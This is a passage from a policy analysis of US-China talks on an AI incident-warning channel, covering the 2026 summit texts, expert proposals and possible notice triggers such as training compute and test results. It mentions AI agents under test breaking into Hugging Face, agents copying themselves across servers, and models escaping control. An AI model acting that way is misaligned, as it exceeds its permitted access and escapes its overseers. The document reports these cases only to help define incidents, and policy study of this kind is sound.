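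The record of earlier agreements is mixed. In February 2023, when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues cite one researcher's explanation that Chinese officers try above all to avoid blame for a mistake. Horowitz and Scharre note that American and Chinese forces still had incidents at sea and in the air after the two countries signed agreements in 1998 and 2014. They find a partial success on the China-India border, where agreements did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but both sides generally avoided firearms, which probably reduced the number of deaths.

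Some critics think that even an incident channel is too ambitious for now. Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is more than the talks can achieve, and that experts should first compare their methods for testing models and reducing risks. Yet they also suggest that each side might commit to contact the other outside scheduled meetings about an urgent development, which is close to a simple incident channel.

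The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns that talks could lead to enforceable limits on American companies, noting that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. A duty to give notice sets no such limits itself, which answers part of this concern. Talks about notice could still lead to limits later, but people who want those limits would see that as a benefit.

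### Who has asked for what

Horowitz and Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems such as drones and robotic ships. Modelled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, it would set rules for how these machines should behave near another country's forces. It could also provide for sharing information about possible deployments in disputed areas, consultation between militaries and a hotline. They offered these ideas for discussion and did not endorse any particular measure.

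Participants in the 2023 workshop on general-purpose models proposed crisis hotlines and incident sharing, including a database of international security incidents caused by AI models. They left open what would count as an incident, why anyone would take part, and how to ensure accurate reports without exposing trade secrets or users' data. They excluded cyber risks, which they thought needed a separate forum, so their proposals did not address break-ins like those of 2026.

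The table compares these two works with several proposals from 2025 and 2026.

| Proposal | Notice before a planned act | Warning of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Possible military deployments in disputed areas | Military consultation, possibly a hotline |
| Shoker and colleagues, 2023 | Not on their list | Hotlines and incident sharing |
| Belfield, 2025 | Plans for training runs, from companies to their own governments | Outside his proposal |
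| Kyle Chan, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, May 2026 | Not mentioned | Official channels and limited information about misuse and safety incidents |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026 | Perhaps, if an "urgent development" includes a new capability | Contact outside scheduled talks |
| Center for American Progress, September 2026 | A working group on testing and restrictions, but no duty of notice | An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns |
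| Jiang, in The Straits Times, September 2026 | Not mentioned | A military hotline for AI incidents |

Horowitz and Scharre come closest to proposing advance notice between rivals, but they had in mind notice of deploying machines in a disputed area, which the other side could often observe. The 2026 proposals in the table are for incident warnings, sometimes alongside technical talks, and none clearly includes a government telling its rival about an upcoming training run or release.

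## What the United States and China have discussed and agreed

The United States and China began official talks on AI almost three years before they agreed on a channel for incidents. When President Biden met President Xi in California in November 2023, their governments announced what Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* describes as a new bilateral channel for consultation on AI. These consultations were meetings between officials and gave neither side a way to send an urgent warning. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety. The Brookings commentary urged both governments to focus on a few concrete problems because the talks could otherwise become another forum for "ritual airing of grievances".

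### Geneva and Lima

The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and held no second session while Biden was in office. According to China-US Focus, the meeting produced no joint statement or concrete decisions, so each government published its own account. The Chinese government called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive, restated its support for the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, and objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The US government called the talks candid and constructive, and said its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Neither account mentions an arrangement to warn the other side of an accident or to announce a new model.

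The delegations seem to have come with different purposes. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China's supporting agencies included its science, planning and industry ministries and the CAC. Geopolitechs interprets the American approach as specialised risk management and the Chinese one as part of a wider effort to steady relations, much like earlier talks on climate. If so, Beijing gained something from the meeting itself, while Washington needed progress on a particular risk. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Geneva meeting stalled and recommend delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts.

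That autumn, a commentary in China Daily (2024) presented an idea closer to notification. It proposed that the two governments discuss setting up departments to detect AI risks and accidents, and that they create a mechanism to communicate about the technology's development and potential risks. Communication about development could include plans for new models. The commentary was not a statement of government policy, and neither government publicly took up the suggestion.

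Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit on one use of AI was easy to promise, because neither country had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision. Even so, it was the most specific statement on AI that the two governments produced under Biden.

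### Experts who talked first

American and Chinese experts discussed AI risks for several years before their governments did. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue. Track II talks are unofficial discussions between experts, often held with their governments' knowledge. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* presents the Brookings-CISS talks as support for both governments. Participants can try out an idea without committing anyone to it, and officials can later adopt or ignore it.

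Several ideas from Tsinghua resemble what the governments later agreed. Tsinghua CISS recommended starting the official dialogue with misuse by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, and suggested confidence-building measures to reduce cyber incidents involving AI. Another Tsinghua CISS text warns that a rival could mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Tsinghua scholar considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow steps, including technical exchanges on testing, exercises in which officials rehearse an AI crisis, and communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents.

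The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, who both hold the Turing Award. The group first met in Britain in October 2023. After meeting in Venice in September 2024, participants called for national AI safety authorities to work together on model registration and disclosure, incident reporting and contingency plans. The Venice proposal went beyond incident warnings, because authorities would learn about a powerful model through registration even if nothing had gone wrong.

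It is hard to know how much these talks influenced the officials. The incident channel of September 2026 closely resembles the Tsinghua proposals, but the break-ins by AI agents that summer gave both governments enough reason to want such a channel. The governments did not adopt the scientists' registration idea, which would have required each country to disclose far more about its companies.

### From Beijing to New York

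President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on AI and non-state actors, but neither government has published one.

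Four months later, the discussion moved from misuse by outsiders to incidents in general. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's economic and trade negotiations, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told the newspaper that it could become the first US-China mechanism designed specifically to manage an AI crisis. He thought it would need designated contact points, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures.

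Chinese officials described the same meetings mainly as trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports on AI as part of the economic and trade consultations. On 24 September the Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing had used almost the same words for the 2024 Geneva talks, calling them the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Trump administration's talks therefore count as a new series, with different leaders and a different place in the relationship.

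Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports a later ministry statement that names He and Bessent as the officials who would establish the dialogue. The two men meet often and can take a proposal directly to their presidents more easily than the Geneva delegations could. The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. ABC Color's *China y EEUU celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026) reports that the current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, He and Bessent could find it politically difficult to continue friendly talks on AI.

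### The agreement of 25 September

The White House published its account of Xi's visit to Washington late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese government's English wording from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

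| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

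The sentences match so closely that the two sides probably negotiated them together and then each used its own name for the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects" the American wording. Beijing avoided contradicting Trump but kept the term "AI" in its own text.

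The difference may cause few problems, because the Trump administration uses "SI" to mean all AI. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for a future system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, an agent's escape from a test today would not count as an SI incident. No official on either side has suggested such a narrow reading, and a one-line definition of an incident would rule it out.

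The description of incidents also changed. On 20 September Bessent had spoken of incidents that could threaten national security, but five days later both texts referred simply to incidents. The broader wording could cover a hospital shut down by accident, but it could also cover almost any software failure. Perhaps the two sides could not agree on a threshold in time for the summit, or preferred to leave it to the next session. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notifications each side would send.

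Nothing in the quoted sentences obliges either government to use the channel. They commit the two sides to establish it and to meet again.

### Plans for the next session

A more detailed agenda came from the Chinese side in early October. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account that belongs to the state broadcaster CCTV, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations. World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* sets out the three areas in which they thought the November session could make progress:

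- **Definitions.** The two sides would classify and grade risks, and decide what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control.
- **Incident notification.** They would settle which incidents a government must report, how soon and with what information. They would also keep records of incidents in order to learn how risks develop.
- **Wider governance.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI governance, and more countries would have a voice.

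The second item is the most concrete public description of an incident notification arrangement from anyone close to the talks. It proposed rules on what each side must report, which goes further than the voluntary arrangement that Karson and Koh recommend. The example given was a model that goes out of control or escapes, when both governments would need to learn the facts at once and judge how serious the danger was. The account relies on unnamed sources, and Beijing could disown it without embarrassment. Washington had published no agenda of its own when World Journal's article appeared.

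Bessent described the American plans on 10 November, at a dinner in New York for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to The Straits Times, he said in prepared remarks that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, paraphrases him as saying that the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, which suggests that officials were still building the channel six weeks after the summit.

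According to EconoTimes, the warnings concern serious incidents involving the sender's own models. That would suit a case where an American company's agent escapes into Chinese networks, but it would fit less well if Chinese defenders discovered the agent first. A rule modelled on Article 3 of the 1971 agreement would cover that second case.

Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing models before release. This exchange is the closest either has publicly come to the subject of advance notice. It could make useful notices possible later, because if Washington told Beijing that a model had reached a dangerous level on a cyber test, Chinese officials would need to know what the test measured to decide how worried to be.

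China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he said cooperation should be the main theme of the relationship and differences should be managed carefully. He also offered to work with Washington to carry out what the presidents had agreed. The parts of his speech that Phoenix TV reports do not mention an alert system, whereas Bessent mentioned both the risk-warning channel and the exchange on testing.

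### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quoted sentence does not mention military decisions. Xi had made nearly the same appeal at the White House in September.

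The claim of a military understanding comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing its scope in three different ways. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

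These versions would produce different rules. Suppose an officer orders an attack by a hundred drones that choose their own targets. The attack would satisfy the last version, because a human launched it, but violate the first, because no human chose the individual targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

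The earlier understanding on nuclear weapons is narrower than the Shenzhen understanding but, on paper, firmer. It applies to one decision that both militaries can easily identify, and the White House published it in writing, whereas the source for the Shenzhen understanding is Bessent's spoken account. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions must be left to humans.

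Trump was less specific about civilian AI. After Shenzhen, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work together on them, as long as the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times). He may have meant testing rules, the incident channel or something that officials had not yet discussed.

### The November session

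It is unclear from public sources whether the promised session took place. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, gave the date as 27 November but named no official who had confirmed it. It also reported that the teams had been in contact several times, in person and online, about the agenda and the list of participants.

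Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on that date. On 25 November, China's Commerce Ministry announced that a new agriculture working group, part of the same trade mechanism as the AI dialogue, had held its first meeting in Beijing, and described the talks as frank, in-depth and constructive. In September, the ministry had also reported the first AI session within days. It would probably have reported a second one too, unless the two sides had agreed to keep it confidential.

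There are at least three explanations for the silence. Officials may have met and said nothing publicly, perhaps because they were still arguing over definitions. They may have postponed the meeting. Or they may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The Korea Times suggested in September that the White House's phrase "by November" referred to the presidents' meeting, and Bessent later said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But the third explanation is hard to reconcile with Caixin's article, which appeared after the Shenzhen meeting and still described the session as upcoming.

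At a meeting in Beijing on 4 December, He Lifeng told Ian Bremmer, the president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, that China and the United States would keep using their trade consultation mechanism to settle differences, according to *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“ Иън Бремър* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The article does not mention AI. Trump and Xi's next opportunity to announce progress is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

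### What each government wants

Washington sees the channel as a way to reduce certain dangers without slowing American companies. Bessent told CNBC that the race for SI and the agreement on military decisions were "two very different" matters, and that the United States had to stay ahead. Trump is warier of any restraint. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents after Trump-Xi meet* (2026). He has also rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology. A channel between two governments fits these views better than a treaty or an international regulator would.

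Beijing's public aims are broader. It wants AI to remain under human control, supports a leading role for the United Nations and expects Washington to treat it as an equal. Equality also matters in how the overall relationship is described. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit described the relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September the wording became "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a state-media commentary, calls the AI dialogue a new support for this relationship. It expresses hope that experience sharing and joint assessment will reduce misjudgements, and criticises countries that build technological and trade barriers.

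American critics of the talks have opposite concerns. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027. Anyone who holds that view would consider an alert after an accident far too late. The R Street Institute is worried about limits on American companies. Both criticisms concern what the talks might lead to or fail to prevent, and neither is an argument against sending a warning when an AI agent has escaped.

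Published criticism in China is mostly aimed at Washington. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China, but it supported dialogue and called for competition within limits. Chinese media work under state supervision, so the lack of printed opposition to the channel is weak evidence of what officials or companies think of it in private.

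### Why notification suited the summits

An incident channel was convenient for two leaders who agreed on little else about AI. Channel NewsAsia's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described the Washington summit as short on breakthroughs. The channel required no new law or change in any company's plans, and it responded to recent, publicly known break-ins. The governments could announce it in September and negotiate the difficult details later.

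It also gave each side a way to test the other's willingness to cooperate. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, considered the September meeting a success because both governments had committed to keep talking, and said that substance would come only after they built trust. Sun saw less need for trust at the start, and thought the governments only had to recognise that they share certain vulnerabilities. The two views are compatible if the first steps are small enough. But a promise to meet in November is a useful test of goodwill only if each side can see whether the other keeps the promise, so an unexplained postponement would be a poor start, even if the reasons were technical.

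American officials have tried to keep chip controls out of the AI dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend the same, and would also leave out policy on open models. The presidents still discussed AI at their Shenzhen meeting in November, even though the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier. Beijing accepts keeping the two issues separate in practice but not in principle, since its officials and newspapers continue to present the restrictions as evidence of bad faith. The two governments have also assigned the AI dialogue to the officials who negotiate tariffs, which makes it easier for either side to trade progress on one for concessions on the other.

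### What the public texts leave open

Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told The Straits Times that an alert mechanism is easy to achieve, but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively. He noted that it did not involve the private sector. The published texts leave most operational details of an arrangement undecided.

| Part | Closest public statement | Still undecided |
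|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Bessent: incidents that could threaten national security, later "serious incidents" | How much harm is enough, and whether theft, misuse and near misses count |
| Offices | He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue | Who sends and receives an alert, and whether someone is on duty at night |
| Deadline | Bessent: prompt warnings | Whether "prompt" means minutes, hours or days, and when the time starts to run |
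| Contents | Yuyuan Tantian: the two sides should decide what information to share | Which facts a first message must contain |
| Obligation | Both governments: agreement to establish a channel | Whether a government must send a warning or merely may |
| Response | Nothing in the texts of 25 and 26 September | Whether the recipient must acknowledge an alert, answer it or help |
| Advance notice | Bessent: exchange of practices for testing before release | Whether either side must ever announce a run, a test or a release |

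The lack of named contacts matters more than the lack of a perfect definition of an incident. Officials could run a channel for months without a perfect definition if they were willing to send a message in doubtful cases, but they would need to know whom to contact. Naming the responsible offices would therefore be the clearest sign of progress at Miami, and the two governments could publish those names without revealing anything about their AI companies.

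Advance notice is at a much earlier stage, since no published text has a clause on it. The Chinese negotiators' proposals go further than anything either government has announced, but even these cover only incidents that have already begun. Both governments would have to make a new political decision to require notice of a training run or a release, and neither has publicly asked the other to do so.

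## Which AI events would require a notice

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 is for "incidents", a word that neither government has defined. Stephen Wu of the investment fund Carthage Capital, quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Advance notice would also need a clear trigger, because developers train and test models all the time.

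Given the same facts, officials in both countries would agree on whether a good trigger had been met. The notice would also have to arrive while the recipient could still use it, and reveal no more than the sender could accept. The main candidates for advance notice are training compute, the size of a computing cluster, a dangerous test result, wide internal use, public release and the publication of weights, but none meets all three requirements.

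### Training compute

Lawmakers have often used training compute as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before a run starts. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

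The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so a notice can be due before training ends. The developer may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that does. The United States and China would have no similar body to correct the threshold's errors.

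Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C₀ operations today will need C₀ / gᵗ operations after t years. The table starts from 10²⁶ operations and shows two possible rates of improvement.

| Improvement per year | Needed today | After one year | After two years |
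|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

A rule fixed at 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss a model with the same capability trained only a year later. Even the European threshold would miss it after about 2.1 years at the slower rate, or 1.3 years at the faster one. Developers also keep buying more chips, so runs of 10²⁶ operations become more common and the rule produces more notices about ordinary models.

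The two governments could lower the threshold every year. If efficiency tripled annually, they would have to cut it by two thirds to keep catching the same capability, and the number of notices would grow quickly. They could instead set the threshold at, say, a tenth of the largest run either side has announced. That would limit the number of notices, but capabilities that were alarming two years earlier could spread without any notice.

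Some dangerous models can be built without a large training run of their own. A developer can use distillation to copy skills from a stronger model, or improve an existing model with better software tools and more time to reason. A compute trigger might also affect the two countries unequally. American companies have easier access to advanced chips, so Washington would probably have to send more notices than Beijing.

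### Computing clusters

The 2023 order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach that figure. At 40% of its theoretical speed, such a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

A large cluster takes many months to build, so a notice about it could arrive long before any dangerous model exists. But the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, and the owner may not have decided which. A developer could also stay below the threshold by spreading a training run over several smaller sites.

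Notice of a new computing cluster might reveal less than a company would fear. Belfield argues that a cluster drawing one gigawatt makes economic sense only for frontier training, and that its power supply is often visible by satellite. A rival may therefore already know that the site exists and guess its purpose. Officials could exchange figures for such clusters once a year, since construction is too slow to require urgent messages.

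### Test results and internal use

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which compute only roughly indicates. The developer learns the result during or after training, which may leave only days to give notice before release. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, since a model that fails with simple tools may succeed with better ones.

Each company sets its own danger levels, so two equally capable models from different developers could be treated differently, with only one requiring a notice. A country whose companies tested very little would have few dangerous results to report. The two governments would need a common test, or at least a shared duty to test. The Center for American Progress quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, which could lead to a common test.

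A full test report could help the recipient copy an attack as well as defend against it. The sender could limit this risk by sharing only the type of danger, such as cyber or biological, and its severity.

Internal use matters because a developer may have a model do much of its AI research before releasing it. The Center for American Progress warns that models that automate the development of their successors could speed up progress beyond what humans can effectively oversee. A rival would learn of that danger from a notice at this stage, when public sources would reveal little.

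A rule could be based on the number of agents at work, the computing power they use or the share of research tasks they complete without a person. But wide internal use has no obvious start date, because researchers tend to hand over small tasks first and larger ones later. Only the developer has the figures, and a rival could learn from them how fast the developer expects to improve. Of the six candidates, governments would probably find notice of wide internal use the hardest to accept.

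### Release and publication of weights

A public release is much easier to identify, though companies often release models in stages. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos while withholding it from the public. A rule would have to set how many outside users a model can have before it counts as released.

The US government already learns of some American releases in advance. According to the Center for American Progress, it used export controls to take the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Officials who negotiate a release with a company could also tell Beijing the date.

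Publishing a model's weights should have its own trigger because the developer cannot reverse it. Advance notice would reveal little beyond the date, since anyone will soon be able to examine the model. The trigger would not cover leaks, thefts, or later changes by users who remove the safeguards. The Center for American Progress describes open-weight models as a centrepiece of China's AI strategy, whereas the leading American laboratories keep their weights private, so Beijing would probably send most of these notices. Combining this trigger with one for training compute would divide the burden more evenly.

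### Who should be told what

Belfield's 2025 paper examines which of these facts a company should publish and which it should share only with trusted parties. It starts from a pledge by sixteen AI companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, and to be open about how they do so. The companies could withhold details if publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share more with trusted parties, such as their home governments.

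Belfield weighs the benefits of disclosing each item against these drawbacks. If a company published its training dates, schools and job centres would have time to prepare for the model. But competitors could use the dates and compute figures to estimate the company's costs or change their own launch dates. A description of the training data could reveal a biological risk, but also provide evidence for copyright lawsuits. He says companies and governments must balance the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing these items, but does not say what the right balance is.

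He is more definite about security. He says a company should publish only enough to show that its protection meets its commitments, and give its government the details. He sees little reason to hide who will test a model. He also expects the extra work to be small, because a company planning a frontier run already has all this information.

Belfield's scheme depends on companies being able to trust their home government with their secrets, so notices between Washington and Beijing would have to leave out anything the scheme reserves for that government. A company could also object if its government passed on commercially sensitive dates and compute figures. A first agreement would probably cover only facts the developer is about to publish anyway, such as the release date and the general type of danger its tests found.

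### What counts as an incident

Officials must be able to apply an incident trigger with little time and few facts. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers human life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A government could send a warning before anyone was hurt, because the event only has to pose a danger. Their definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, and they would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels.

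Officials would still have to judge which events are urgent and large-scale, and a government embarrassed by an accident would have a motive to call it small.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* relies on numbers instead. A government should report an incident within 48 hours if an AI system causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to more than one person;
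- economic losses of more than $200,000;
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour.

The numerical thresholds leave less room for argument but produce some strange results. Washington would have to tell Beijing if a self-driving car seriously injured two passengers in Phoenix, but the injury threshold would not apply if the car killed one pedestrian and injured nobody else. An agent that had copied itself onto servers in ten countries but caused no damage might not count either, although an early warning could do the most good at that stage. A $200,000 loss is so small for a large company that the government receiving the notices could get more reports than it could use.

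The AI monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm (*US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises*, 2026). This distinction explains part of the difference between the numerical proposal, which mostly covers harm that has occurred, and Karson and Koh, who also include the most urgent hazards.

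Neither definition requires an effect in the other country. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents has such a condition, and a similar one for AI would remove the Phoenix crash from the list.

Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, depends on what the agent does, not on the damage it causes. Officials could apply it as soon as they discovered an intrusion, but it would also cover a shopping agent that got past a website's login page. Chan's focus on serious physical or economic harm would exclude that case. But officials who waited for proof of harm might not send a warning until after a hospital's computers had failed.

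Melanie Sisson told VOA that potential incidents fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. Her categories would help officials choose a response, but they would be hard to use for deciding when to send a notice, because the cause may be unknown when the warning is most urgent.

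The experts' ideas could be combined. If an agent entered the other country's hospitals, power grid or military networks without permission, its home government would send a warning regardless of the damage. For less important systems, it would send one only if the harm passed a threshold. This would avoid most trivial warnings without delaying the most urgent ones until the damage was estimated.

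Agreeing on definitions may take time. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that "loss of control" has many different definitions in China. In a post before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV also called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition. The Center for American Progress would define such threats narrowly at first and widen the definition later. It wants the definition mainly to decide when to slow AI development, but the same approach would suit an incident channel.

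In the dialogue Godek and Elmgren propose, officials would develop shared definitions and review incidents afterwards. They could then improve a rough definition by discussing whether particular cases should have led to a warning.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the incident shows how much the definitions differ. Both companies are American, and The National Interest (2026) notes that the break-in did not hurt ordinary people.

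| Rule | Notice to Beijing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo | Yes | Agents entered internet resources in one of the two countries without permission |
| Chan | Probably not | No serious physical or economic harm is known |
| Karson and Koh | Debatable | The agents endangered property, but officials could disagree about whether this required a large-scale response |
| Numerical thresholds | Possibly | The answer could depend on whether the cost of investigation counts as a loss |

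The 48-hour deadline would also have been hard to meet. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July the company found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI disclosed it, according to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. A deadline counted from the end of the attack would have passed on 15 July, five days before OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. The governments could instead count from when a developer identifies its own model as responsible, but then a slow investigation would delay the notice.

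If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform, Chinese investigators might have known about the attack for about a week without knowing who was behind it. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI said that people would call the intrusion cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. An incident rule should therefore let the victim's government ask for information before either side knows whose model is responsible.

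Even the real case had a Chinese connection. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Developers around the world download models from Hugging Face, so damage there could have spread to Chinese users. A rule limited to cross-border effects would have to account for where a platform's users are as well as where the platform is based.

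### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem, because a dangerous capability is not an incident. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI called it the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal safety rules, a model reaches that level if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

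None of the incident definitions would clearly require the United States to warn China about Astra based on that designation alone. Karson and Koh's definition comes closest because it includes danger, but it requires a discrete event. A trigger based on dangerous test results would cover the model directly.

The timing of a notice would depend on how certain a result had to be to trigger one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September and began a limited release on 3 September. A rule that covered suspected results would have given Beijing 27 days' notice of the release, compared with two days under a rule that required a confirmed result.

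OpenAI made both statements publicly. As with Mythos, an official notice would therefore have helped only if it came earlier or added detail. Washington could have explained the tests and the safeguards, which included limiting Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A notice that mentioned the Critical level but not this restriction could have caused unnecessary alarm.

"Critical" is also an OpenAI category. If an agreement used the word without a shared definition, a Chinese developer with a model as capable as one OpenAI would rate Critical could truthfully say that it had no Critical model.

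### A Chinese open-weight release

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights in July 2026. A trigger based on releases would have required China to notify the United States in advance. A trigger based on compute might have missed the model, and one based on test results would have depended on what Moonshot or Chinese officials had tested.

Incident rules fit open weights poorly because publishing a model's weights does not in itself harm anyone. Suppose a criminal gang in another country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and months later uses it to attack an American bank. The developer does not control that copy and may not know about the attack. Bessent has described the channel as covering serious incidents involving each side's own models, but the two governments could disagree about whether this copy still counts as China's. Even after a prompt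 warning, nobody could recall the other copies.

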